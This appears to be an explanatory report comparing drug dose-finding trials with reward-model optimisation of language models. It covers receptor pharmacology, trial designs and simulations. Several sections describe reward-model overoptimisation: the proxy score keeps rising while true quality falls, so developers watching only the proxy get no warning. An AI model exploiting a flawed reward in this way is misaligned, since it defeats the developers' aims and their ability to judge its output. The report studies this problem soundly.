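# Non-monotone efficacy in drug dose-finding and in reward-model optimisation: what carries over

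## Drug doses, reward models and the question

Dose-finding is the stage of drug development in which researchers work out how much of a new drug to give patients. Reward-model optimisation is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from a second model, which has been trained to imitate human judgement. In both cases, researchers or developers increase the strength of an intervention step by step, and the benefit may rise for a while and then level off or fall.

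Statisticians call a curve monotone if it never falls (or never rises) as its input increases. A curve that rises and then stays level has a plateau. One that rises to a single maximum and then falls is single-peaked, or umbrella-shaped. Designers of cancer trials have worked with plateaus and single peaks since the 2000s. Researchers have systematically measured the corresponding curves for language models only since 2022, so this report examines how much they can borrow from the older field.

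### How cancer trials choose a dose

Patients normally first receive a new cancer drug in a phase I trial, which mainly tests its toxicity. Doctors give the first few participants a low dose and observe them closely. If their side effects are minor, the next few receive a higher dose. According to Stanford Medicine, this continues until the doctors find a dose that is likely to work and has acceptable side effects. Phase II then tests for early signs of efficacy at that dose. Some newer trials combine the two phases. *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* (Mukherjee, Moscovici and Liu, 2025) discusses these "seamless" phase I/II designs, which track toxicity and efficacy together.

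Most designs record two yes/no outcomes for each patient, whether they had a dose-limiting toxicity (a side effect serious enough to count against the dose) and whether the tumour responded. For solid tumours, *Phase I/II Design for Selecting Subgroup‐Specific Optimal Biological Doses for Prespecified Subgroups* gives the usual criteria. A side effect counts from grade 3 upwards on a standard severity scale, or at grade 4 if it affects the blood; response depends on the diameter of selected lesions before and after treatment. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, reviewed 722 papers on trial methods and found that over 80% treat toxicity as yes/no, as do over 70% of those with an efficacy outcome. Tumour response is a surrogate endpoint, an early or easily measured outcome that stands in for the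 one that matters, such as survival.

Each dose therefore has two unknown probabilities, and the trial has only a few patients from whom to estimate them. If three of ten patients respond, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true response rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Phase I trials traditionally sought the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose rate of serious side effects stays within a preset limit, often between 10% and 30%. This goal suited chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells in general. The US FDA's guidance to drug makers, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), traces the approach to chemotherapy's steep dose-response relationships, its limited specificity, and the willingness of patients without good alternatives to accept severe side effects. If efficacy and toxicity both rise with every increase in dose, the most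 effective tolerable dose is also the highest tolerable dose, so a trial can find it without measuring efficacy.

That logic can fail for molecularly targeted agents, drugs that act on a specific molecule or pathway in the tumour. Once such a drug has occupied its target, for instance, a larger dose may add only side effects. The FDA also points out that patients may take these drugs for months or years, so even mild side effects become hard to bear.

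Zang, Lee and Yuan, in *Adaptive Designs for Identifying Optimal Biological Dose for Molecularly Targeted Agents*, cite figures for 135 patients in phase I trials of targeted drugs at the Royal Marsden Hospital. After three months, the cancer had not progressed in 21% of patients on up to a third of the maximum tolerated dose, 50% of those on roughly the middle third, and 31% of those on higher doses. The investigators had grouped patients by the dose they happened to receive, and the trials covered more than one drug, so the figures suggest that efficacy peaks at middle doses but don't establish it.

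For such drugs the goal becomes finding the optimal biological dose, which Zang and colleagues define as the lowest safe dose that reaches the highest efficacy rate. If five doses produce response rates of 10, 30, 50, 50 and 50 per cent, and only the first four are safe, the maximum tolerated dose is the fourth, but the optimal biological dose is the third because the fourth brings no further benefit. Definitions vary, and Mukherjee and colleagues instead choose the dose with the best trade-off between benefit and harm, measured by a utility score that clinicians help to set.

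Riviere and colleagues found 491 new designs in papers from 1990 to September 2025. Of these, 59.3% still select a dose based on toxicity alone, and 40.7% aim to find an optimal biological dose. But sometimes there is no maximum tolerated dose to find. *Targeting PI3Kδ in cancer* reports a survey of early trials of 81 targeted drugs that were later approved. The trials identified an optimal biological dose for 32 of the drugs but found no maximum tolerated dose for 19 of those 32.

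### How a learned reward steers a language model

A language model answers a prompt piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to learned probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding outcomes, the model is called a policy. A policy is a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and training changes those probabilities.

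To reward good answers, developers need a number for "good", and no formula supplies one. They collect comparisons instead. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better, and a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, learns from thousands of such choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models from human feedback, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

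P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two answers have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, the annotator picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. The scale has no natural zero and no ceiling, whereas a response rate in a drug trial always lies between 0 and 100%.

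The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is the quality that people want. The two differ because the reward model learned from limited and inconsistent evidence. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. Their reward models, trained on synthetic labels, predicted the preferred answer in 60–75% of held-out comparisons.

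Measuring true reward with human judges is expensive, so experimenters often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and could then score any answer with both the gold model and a proxy. Because the gold model is still a model, a curve measured against it is only indirect evidence about human preferences.

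Two common methods use a reward model to apply optimisation pressure, which means pushing the policy towards high proxy reward. Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n applies more pressure without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model through many small updates that raise the average proxy reward of its answers. Pressure grows with the number of training steps, and developers can restrain it with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

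The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and that the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After optimisation, A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1. The KL divergence is

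0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. An unchanged policy would score zero, while one that always gave answer A would score ln 2, or about 0.693, the largest value possible in this example.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If A's proxy reward is one point higher than B's in the two-answer example, the ideal policy gives A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.25, so the same difference in reward moves the policy further when the penalty is weaker.

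The KL divergence for best-of-n can be calculated without simulation. If no two answers tie, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many answers.

### Which curve falls

Coste and colleagues write that optimising a fixed reward model almost always improves the learned score, but that the true reward improves only for an initial period and then often begins to regress. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept growing. People sometimes describe this problem as "reward goes up and then comes down", which is wrong for the learned score.

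In best-of-n sampling, the average proxy score cannot fall as n grows, because the best of sixteen draws scores on average at least as high as the best of eight. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score has a strong tendency to rise but is not guaranteed to, because a training run can become unstable and collapse. A developer who watches only the proxy gets no warning when real usefulness declines. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert describes a typical run as looking healthy even though measures of real usefulness have peaked and started to fall.

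The range in which more proxy reward brings less true reward is called overoptimisation. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy, as Lambert explains, gets better at earning proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong thing to optimise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that high proxy reward goes along with genuine quality early in training, so the mismatch hardly shows at that stage.

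True reward does not always fall as optimisation continues. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), true preference can level off or decline. Coste and colleagues saw no fall under best-of-n when they used the lowest score from five reward models, although they had to stop at n = 12,500 and cannot rule out a decline at larger n. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer directly, and such verifiable rewards are, according to Lambert, much less prone to overoptimisation than learned ones. Partly for that reason, the KL penalty is becoming less common, and the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models of 2026, leave it out.

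### Three questions in one

No published study appears to compare non-monotone efficacy in dose-finding with overoptimisation of a reward model. The closest is *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), which uses mathematical models of drug dosing to limit how often an AI system repeats a behaviour. It is based on hormesis, the pattern in which a small amount of something helps and a large amount harms, and its worked example is an AI that makes paperclips. It does not use the designs of dose-finding trials or measured curves of proxy and true reward.

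Other work carries ideas in the opposite direction, using reinforcement learning to run drug trials. Riviere and colleagues list a few trial designs built on it, and *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) matches its terms to those of dose-finding: the agent is the procedure that selects doses, the environment is the patients' response, and an action is the dose for the next group. This work leaves open whether reward models go wrong in the same way as drugs. So there is direct evidence about each field, but any claim that a finding carries over from one to the other is an inference.

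A useful first question is whether true reward, plotted against optimisation pressure, follows the same kinds of curve as response rate plotted against dose. Asking whether the two problems are "the same" is too broad to answer, but we can compare the curves by measurement, at least over the range tested.

A drug's dose-response curve and a reward model's optimisation curve can look identical for unrelated reasons. The drug's benefit may level off because the drug has occupied its target, while true reward may level off because the reward model misjudges unusual answers. When the causes are unrelated, knowing how to fix one problem gives no guidance on how to fix the other.

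A statistical procedure that assumes only a single peak could work in both fields even if the mechanisms have nothing in common. It could also fail to carry over where the shapes agree, because the data differ. A phase I trial has few patients, and its statisticians must not give them a dose that already looks too toxic. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the bad answers harmed nobody. Gao and colleagues could estimate the scores for smaller values of n from the answers they had drawn for the largest. But they had a gold model to score the answers. A developer who must pay people to judge true reward has far fewer observations, and is in that respect closer to the trial statistician.

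## Why a drug's efficacy can rise, level off or fall with dose

Many drugs work by attaching to a receptor, a protein that changes a cell's behaviour when a suitable molecule binds to it. The body contains a limited number of receptors, so once a drug has occupied most of them, a larger dose adds little effect and the benefit levels off. A fall in benefit at higher doses needs some further cause. Pharmacologists know of several, but there is little clear evidence that such falls occur in patients.

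### How receptor binding produces a plateau

Drug molecules continually attach to receptors and drop off again. Suppose that a fraction θ of the receptors has drug attached. New attachments happen at a rate proportional to the drug's concentration, d, multiplied by the fraction of receptors still free, 1 − θ. Detachments happen at a rate proportional to θ. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

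k₁ × d × (1 − θ) = k₂ × θ,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for attachment and detachment. Solving for θ gives

θ = d / (K + d), with K = k₂/k₁.

K is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors. FDA's *Fit for Purpose Integrated Review*, which assesses a dose-finding method from the drug company Pfizer, sets out the step from binding to benefit: the model takes the response to be proportional to the share of receptors that the drug occupies. If concentration also rises in proportion to dose, d can stand for the dose, and the result is the Emax model:

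response = E0 + Emax × d / (ED50 + d).

E0 is the response on placebo, Emax is the largest improvement over placebo that the drug can produce, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of that improvement. Three times ED50 produces 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, of Emax, and nine times ED50 produces 9/(1 + 9), or 90%.

If 10% of patients respond without the drug and Emax is 40 percentage points, the response rate at ED50 is 30%. Tripling that dose raises the rate by 10 points to 40%, and tripling it again adds only 6 points, for a rate of 46%. The rate keeps approaching 50% as the dose increases but never reaches it.

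This curve never becomes flat, but a trial would need about 1,065 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 46% at the usual 5% significance level. With a few dozen patients, a slow rise looks the same as a true plateau, which makes the optimal biological dose hard to identify. Efficacy on an exact Emax curve is always greatest at the highest safe dose, so someone has to decide how small a gain to ignore.

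A fuller version of the formula raises both d and ED50 to a power, λ, which sets how steeply the effect rises. Banerjee, Klesczewski and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-Analysis of Clinical Dose Response and Its Application* that the dose giving 90% of the maximum effect is nine times ED50 when λ is 1, 81 times when λ is 0.5 and only about 1.5 times when λ is 5. From past trials, they estimate that λ lies between 0.5 and 2 for roughly 90% of drugs. When the drug helps, the formula can only rise towards a ceiling, whatever the value of λ, so a statistician who fits it to a curve that falls will miss the fall.

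Efficacy can also level off for reasons other than receptor saturation. *First-in-class, first-in-human phase I results of targeted agents*, a review of trials presented at a 2008 cancer conference, describes two contrasting drugs. Patients taking GDC-0449 had the same steady level of drug in their blood at every dose tested, so the investigators took the lowest dose into phase II. Because higher doses did not produce a lasting rise in blood levels, it didn't matter whether any receptors were still free. With BMS-663513, an antibody, blood levels rose with the dose, but side effects and response seemed unrelated to dose.

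Nivolumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours, is a better-known case. Investigators tested 1, 3 and 10 mg per kg of body weight without reaching a maximum tolerated dose, then added groups of patients at 0.1 and 0.3 mg/kg after seeing early signs of activity. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* interprets the results as a flat dose-efficacy curve, which would mean that a hundredfold increase in dose brought no clear gain.

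### Why a larger dose can work less well

Some experimental cancer drugs have one end that binds a protein the tumour needs and another that binds part of the cell's machinery for destroying proteins. The drug works only while it binds both, because the machinery must be next to the protein to mark it for destruction. At high concentrations, different drug molecules tend to occupy the protein and the machinery. Few molecules then join the two, so the drug becomes less effective. Pharmacologists call this the hook effect.

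A short calculation shows the shape. Assume that the drug far outnumbers both of its partners and that binding at one end does not affect the other. The amount of three-part complex is then proportional to

d / ((K₁ + d) × (K₂ + d)),

where K₁ and K₂ are the concentrations at which each end, on its own, would occupy half of its partner. The expression peaks where d equals the square root of K₁ × K₂. If both constants equal K, the complex is at its maximum at concentration K, at 75% of the maximum at 3K and at 36% at 9K. An ordinary drug with the same constant would go from 50% to 75% to 90% of its full effect over those concentrations.

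Chemists have measured this pattern in the laboratory with dBET1, a two-ended molecule that targets the protein BRD4. The complex was most abundant at a middle concentration and scarcer at higher ones. Patients would see the fall only if a tolerable dose produced a concentration beyond the peak.

A drug can also have opposite effects at different concentrations. Vemurafenib treats melanomas with a mutated BRAF gene by blocking a growth signal. In cells without the mutation, the drug strengthens this signal at low concentrations and suppresses it at high ones. The proteins that carry the signal work in pairs. When vemurafenib attaches to one protein in a pair, it activates the other, but at higher concentrations it attaches to both and shuts them down. Some patients develop new skin tumours during treatment because the drug strengthens the signal in these cells.

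Drugs that act on the immune system may become less effective at high doses. Takeda and Kojima (2026), in *A seamless dose-optimization design for monotherapy and combination therapy*, list three possible reasons: high doses may exhaust the T cells that attack the tumour, increase the number of regulatory T cells (which restrain immune attacks), or cause so much inflammation that immune function suffers.

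Two opposing effects can produce a peak in efficacy even when each follows an ordinary Emax curve, which rises with dose and levels off. Suppose a drug's helpful action adds 60 × d/(1 + d) percentage points to the response rate at dose d, and a harmful action, which needs a higher dose, subtracts 60 × d/(20 + d). The net gain is 27 points at d = 1, 37 at d = 3, 35 at d = 9 and 23 at d = 27.

The last cause, which lies outside the tumour, is that patients with severe side effects skip doses, take breaks or stop treatment. In the trial that led to the first approval of cabozantinib, for a rare thyroid cancer, doctors reduced the dose for 79% of the patients who received the drug. Suppose patients take a moderate dose, three times ED50, on 90% of days and a high dose, nine times ED50, on 60% of days. If the effect vanishes on missed days, the moderate dose produces on average 67.5% of the maximum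 effect (0.9 × 75%) and the high dose 54% (0.6 × 90%).

In this example, efficacy falls as the prescribed dose increases, although it would still rise with the dose the patient swallows. Better control of side effects could restore the benefit of the higher dose, whereas with a two-ended drug it would let patients take doses further past the peak.

### The Royal Marsden patients

Postel-Vinay, Arkenau and colleagues (2009), in *Clinical benefit in Phase-I trials of novel molecularly targeted agents*, examined whether patients at the Royal Marsden Hospital who joined a phase I trial early, and so received a low dose, were at a disadvantage. They conclude that benefit may not be confined to doses near the maximum tolerated dose, and describe their results as suitable only for generating hypotheses. Zang and colleagues cite these patients as evidence that efficacy can peak at middle doses, which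 is a stronger claim than Postel-Vinay and colleagues make.

The three-month non-progression rates were 21% (6 of 28 patients) at low doses, 50% (11 of 22) at middle doses and 31% (26 of 85) at high doses. The statistical test gave P = 0.9, which is far from significant. But the test the paper describes is designed to detect a steady trend across the groups, and it tends to miss a peak in the middle.

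A chi-squared test for any difference between the groups, applied to the published counts, gives P = 0.09. This is more suggestive but still compatible with chance, especially as the investigators had not set out to look for a peak. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 28% to 72% for the middle group and 8% to 41% for the lowest group.

More patients would have narrowed these intervals, but the groups would still have mixed different drugs, which is the larger problem. The 135 patients came from 15 trials of drugs with 13 different targets. Even if no drug's efficacy changed with dose, the pooled figures could show a peak. In the invented example below, one drug works in 60% of patients and another in 20%, whatever the dose.

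| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X (60% at every dose) | 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 20 |
| Drug Y (20% at every dose) | 4 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 12 of 60 |
| Both drugs | 7 of 25 (28%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

The pooled percentages are close to the real ones, and the peak arises entirely because patients in the middle group happened to receive the better drug more often. The Royal Marsden paper does not rule this out, because it does not break the results down by drug and dose together.

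The doses were also not assigned at random. Postel-Vinay and colleagues used a score developed at the hospital to compare the groups' prognosis at the start, and found that similar shares of patients (36%, 41% and 40%) had the better scores. That rules out a difference in general prognosis as the explanation, but a general score cannot correct for differences in the drugs or in how fast particular tumours grow.

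The other outcomes don't settle the matter either. Median survival was 30, 48 and 41 weeks in the low-, middle- and high-dose groups, which again favours the middle, but the differences could easily be due to chance (P = 0.7). Three of the five patients whose tumours shrank substantially were in the middle group. But the median duration of non-progression was longest in the low-dose group, at 23 weeks, compared with 19 in the middle and 15 in the high-dose group. The percentages are also calculated from all 135 patients, including five whose tumour response doctors could not evaluate because of side effects. Toxicity could therefore lower the measured benefit even if the drugs still worked in everyone who could take them.

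Treatment may even have made no difference to most of these patients, and the figures may mainly describe slow-growing cancers. Postel-Vinay and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that some tumours did shrink, and not only at the highest doses.

Takeda and Kojima cite the paper for the idea that high doses of immune drugs may exhaust T cells, but its data can't support that idea. The paper reports no measurements of T cells, and its list of drug targets includes none of the immune checkpoints that drugs such as nivolumab act on.

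### How often large collections of trials find a fall

Much larger collections of data exist for other diseases. Thomas, Roy and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analyses of clinical dose response*, examined 76 studies of 33 Pfizer compounds and, separately, 105 studies of 66 FDA-approved compounds. They concluded that most clinical dose-response curves look like Emax curves. One of the FDA-approved compounds may have lost efficacy at higher doses. Thomas and Roy (2017), in *Analysis of Clinical Dose–Response in Small-Molecule Drug Development*, looked for a loss of efficacy at the highest doses of drugs approved between 2009 and 2014, and again judged that the Emax model fitted well.

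By 2019 the collection had grown to about 225 compounds and 315 studies, and Banerjee and colleagues counted two likely falls in efficacy. They estimated that between 1% and 10% of compounds have a clinically important fall. The range is wide because a fall is hard to detect in a typical study.

Pfizer later asked the FDA to endorse a method that uses this history to estimate a new drug's curve. The collection contains 199 compounds according to the FDA review, but 208 according to Pfizer's replies, which were published with the review. In those replies, Pfizer reports that other data confirmed falling efficacy for two compounds, which its statisticians left out when fitting the model. Their check for falling efficacy, with a threshold of 5%, flagged four more. An ordinary test at that threshold would flag about ten of 208 compounds by chance even if none of the curves fell, so the four flags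 are not evidence that more of the curves fall.

Many researchers still believe that efficacy often falls at higher doses, and Pfizer's statisticians suspect that poorly chosen trial doses create this impression. When every dose in a trial lies on the plateau, chance determines which one looks best. With four equally effective doses and equal numbers of patients, one of the three lower doses will have the best result in 75% of trials, and efficacy will appear to fall between that dose and the highest. Phase I cancer trials should be especially prone to this because their groups are so small.

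This is good evidence against assuming a peak by default, but we can learn little from it about how often targeted cancer drugs have one, because all these collections exclude cancer drugs. They also favour successes, since the compounds had won approval or shown that they worked in at least one trial. The FDA reviewers suggest that companies may have dropped many drugs with unusual curves before testing them in people.

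Narrow dose ranges also limit what trials can show. For half of the approved compounds in the 2014 analysis, the highest dose was no more than four times the lowest. When λ is 1, a fourfold range starting at ED50 covers only 50% to 80% of the maximum effect, and covering 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold range. Pfizer's compounds had a wider median range, at 16-fold. Nineteen of the approved compounds had no more than two active doses plus placebo. Trials cannot detect a fall in efficacy that begins above the highest tested dose.

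Two cases from Pfizer's replies show how this affects the curves. One drug, for an inherited form of very high cholesterol, was tested at five doses over an eightfold range, and its effect rose in nearly a straight line. The 90% interval for ED50 ran from 25 to 1,183, but the highest dose tested was only about 57, so it was impossible to tell from the data where the curve would begin to flatten. A drug for dermatitis was tested at two doses, 150 and 300 mg, which both appeared to lie on the plateau. With about 224 patients in each group, the plateau was clear, but the rise towards it occurred somewhere below the lowest dose.

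The check for falling efficacy has little power when the drug's effect is small compared with the variation between patients. The reviewers call its power "extremely low" in Pfizer's simulations of such studies. FDA's *Determination Letter* of August 2022 accepted the method on four conditions, one of which is that this check must suit the study.

### Cancer trials that compare doses

In *Is more better?*, Brock, Homer and colleagues (2021) collected results for each dose from 115 reports of cancer dose-finding trials published between 2008 and 2014, and found very little evidence that efficacy always rises with dose. This undermines the assumption behind trials that seek only a maximum tolerated dose. It does not show that efficacy falls, because the results would look much the same if efficacy levelled off or rose too slowly to detect in small groups.

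Some targeted drugs appear to work better at higher doses. L-DOS47 is an antibody-based drug for lung cancer. After its phase I trial ended, investigators divided 48 patients into four groups by dose. According to *Safety of unconventional antibody-drug conjugate L-DOS47 in a phase I/II monotherapy study*, the highest-dose group had the largest share of patients without progression at 16 weeks. But nobody's tumour shrank enough to count as a response, and none of the 19 phase II patients who could be assessed had a response. The trend is about as weak as the Royal Marsden peak, for similar reasons.

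Random assignment removes the worst of these problems, because patients on different doses then differ only by chance. Two recent lung cancer trials randomised patients between doses. DESTINY-Lung02, published in 2023, tested trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to tumour cells. Tumours responded in 49% of 102 patients on 5.4 mg/kg and 56% of 50 patients on 6.4 mg/kg. Inflammation or scarring of the lungs, a dangerous side effect, affected about 13% of patients on the lower dose and 28% on the higher. The higher dose was clearly more harmful, but its benefit is uncertain, because the seven-point gain in response has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −10 to +24 points.

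In a randomised part of the CodeBreaK 100 trial, patients took either 240 or 960 mg a day of sotorasib, a drug that blocks a mutated form of the protein KRAS. Of the 105 patients on the lower dose, 25% responded, compared with 33% of the 104 on the higher dose. The approximate confidence interval for the difference is −4 to +20 percentage points, so the fourfold increase in dose may have raised the response rate moderately or not at all.

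In both trials the higher dose had the higher response rate, so neither is evidence that efficacy falls within the range tested. But neither trial could have located a peak, because that takes at least three doses.

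## Trial designs that do not assume efficacy keeps rising

*uTPI* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a cancer vaccine trial with four doses. Doctors could assess the immune response of six patients at each dose. From the lowest dose to the highest, 0, 4, 3 and 1 of them responded, and the investigators recommended the second dose. But they had raised the dose using a rule based only on toxicity, and no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, so new patients kept going to higher doses. About 65% of the patients received one of the top two doses, and only 18% received the recommended dose.

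The numbers are too small to establish that efficacy fell. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives P = 0.24 for the difference between the second and fourth doses. Even so, the trial treated most of its patients at doses that its results gave little reason to prefer. Statisticians have proposed many designs that use responses as well as side effects to choose the next patients' dose, and that allow efficacy to level off or fall.

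### Ruling out unsafe doses

Zang and colleagues proposed three such designs, which share a safety rule. A dose is admissible, meaning that investigators may give it to patients, as long as

P(q > φ, given the results so far) < C,

where q is the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at that dose, φ is the highest acceptable rate and C is a threshold. In the simulations φ is 30% and C is 80%, so a dose stays available until the investigators are at least 80% sure that it is too toxic.

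To calculate this probability, statisticians describe their initial uncertainty about q with a beta distribution with parameters a and b. After x toxicities among n patients, the parameters become a + x and b + n − x. Zang and colleagues suggest that a and b should add up to about 0.5, so that the initial assumptions count for no more than half a patient. They also choose a and b so that every untried dose starts just inside the limit, for instance with a 75% probability of being too toxic. With these settings, the probability drops to about 9% if none of the first three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, and to 59% if one does. If two do, it rises to 93%, which rules the dose out.

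These designs assume that toxicity never falls as the dose increases, though they don't assume this of efficacy. If the estimated probability falls from one dose to the next, statisticians replace both values with their average and repeat this until no falls remain. This method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve among all those that never fall. Suppose two of three patients had toxicities at dose 2 but only one of three did at dose 3. The probabilities of 93% and 59% average to 76%, so both doses stay admissible, although dose 2 would have failed on its own results.

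### Following the slope

Hunsberger and colleagues had proposed a simpler method in 2005, the slope-sign design, for drugs with little toxicity. As Zang and colleagues describe it, investigators treat patients at a few neighbouring doses and fit a straight line to the response rates. If the line slopes upwards, they go up a dose and fit a new line to the latest results. Otherwise they end the trial and recommend the dose with the highest response rate. The aim is to find the lowest dose on the plateau.

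With three equally spaced doses and equal numbers of patients, the slope depends only on the difference in observed response rate between the lowest and highest doses. A trial can therefore easily stop too early. If the true response rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, and three patients receive each dose, there is a 25% chance that the highest dose produces no more responses than the lowest. The trial would then end while efficacy was still rising steeply. However, such trials are small, averaging about 12 patients in Zang and colleagues' simulations.

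### Three ways to look for a peak

The first of Zang and colleagues' own designs uses a formula that can rise and then fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βd + γd²,

where p is the response rate at dose d. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, can take any value, while p always stays between 0 and 100%. If γ is negative, the curve peaks at d = −β/(2γ). Statisticians rescale the doses before fitting the curve, and choose initial distributions for α, β and γ that make a dramatic jump between neighbouring doses unlikely, such as from 1% to 50%. Without this restraint, the first few patients could produce absurd curves.

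A trial with this quadratic logistic design then runs as follows:

1. Investigators give the first group of patients the lowest dose, or another that the doctors specify.
2. They update the set of admissible doses from the toxicity results.
3. They find the admissible dose with the highest estimated response rate. If it is above or below the current dose, they move one level towards it, and otherwise they stay.
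4. After the last group, they recommend the admissible dose with the highest estimate.

A quadratic curve is symmetrical around its peak and cannot level off, so fitting one may misplace the peak if the true curve has a different shape.

The isotonic design needs no formula for how the response rate depends on dose. It assumes only that the rate never falls before the best dose and never rises after it. Nobody knows the best dose in advance, so statisticians try each dose in turn as the peak. They fit a never-falling curve to the doses up to that peak and a never-rising curve to the doses above it. Then they keep the version with the smallest sum of squared differences between the fitted and observed rates.

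Zang and colleagues illustrate the averaging with three doses at which 1 of 10, 3 of 10 and 1 of 5 patients respond. If the curve is not allowed to fall, the rates at doses 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. Pooling their patients gives (3 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 4/15, so the fitted rates are 1/10, 4/15 and 4/15, and the sum of squared differences between fitted and observed rates is 0.0056. If the curve is allowed to peak at dose 2, the fit leaves the observed rates unchanged and the sum is zero.

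The recommendation here is dose 2 under both fits. On the never-falling curve, doses 2 and 3 tie for the highest rate, and the design takes the lowest dose in a tie. The fits differ only over dose 3, which is worse than dose 2 on the other curve. The evidence for that difference is very weak. If two of the five patients at dose 3 had responded instead of one, the rate there would have been 40%, and the peak would have moved to that dose. Similarly, in the vaccine trial, a never-falling curve pools the top three doses at 8 of 18 patients, and the lowest of those is again dose 2.

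The isotonic fit follows the data so closely that chance can easily hide a plateau. If two doses both have a true response rate of 50% and ten patients have received each, the higher dose will have more responses in 41% of trials. It will then look better, although the lower dose is the optimal biological dose.

Isotonic regression also can't estimate the response rate at an untried dose. So if the current dose is both the best so far and the highest tried, investigators go up one level, provided the next dose is admissible. Otherwise, as in the quadratic design, they move one level towards the dose with the best estimate or stay where they are.

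The local logistic design uses only the trend around the current dose. In the recommended version, investigators start by treating one group at each of the two lowest doses. Statisticians then fit a straight line to the log-odds of response at the current dose and the one below, and calculate the probability that the line slopes upwards. In the simulations, investigators move up if this probability is above 40% and the next dose is admissible, move down if it is below 30%, and otherwise treat another group at the same dose.

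These cut-offs favour higher doses. If two doses have produced identical results, the probability of an upward slope is about 50%, so the trial moves up. If efficacy has plateaued, the trial will tend to keep raising the dose until toxicity stops it or efficacy appears to fall by chance.

Around a peak, the trial could go back and forth between doses indefinitely, because observed response rates rise up to the peak and fall just above it. To prevent this, investigators check the slope above the current dose before they return to a higher dose they have already tried. The local line guides dose choices only during the trial. At the end, statisticians fit the isotonic curve with a peak to all the data and recommend the lowest dose with the highest estimated response rate.

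### How often simulated trials find the right dose

Zang and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials per scenario, with five doses and up to 30 patients in groups of three. For comparison, they included a traditional design in which investigators first look for the maximum tolerated dose with the "3+3" rule. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three receive a higher dose, and if one does, three more receive the same dose. If two of those three or six patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, the dose is considered too high. The investigators then randomise the remaining patients between the maximum tolerated dose and the dose below it.

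The table gives the percentage of trials that ended with the right dose, which is the most effective one with a true toxicity rate of at most 30%.

| Scenario | Right dose | Slope-sign | Traditional | Quadratic logistic | Isotonic | Local logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Peak at dose 4, just within the toxicity limit | 4 | 30.3 | 21.6 | 31.1 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| 2. Peak at dose 2 | 2 | 59.1 | 24.4 | 64.4 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
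| 3. Peak at dose 4, well within the limit | 4 | 38.7 | 43.6 | 36.4 | 52.7 | 62.8 |
| 4. Peak at dose 4, which is too toxic | 3 | 48.1 | 30.4 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| 5. Efficacy rises throughout, dose 5 too toxic | 4 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 44.5 | 53.3 | 64.6 |
| 6. Plateau from dose 3, which is too toxic | 2 | 36.7 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 39.3 |

In scenario 1, the true response rates are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 55%. The traditional design finds the right dose in 21.6% of trials, hardly better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five doses at random. This is partly because of its toxicity rule. The true toxicity rate at dose 4 is exactly 30%, and a trial that follows the 3+3 rule gets through the first four doses only about 29% of the time.

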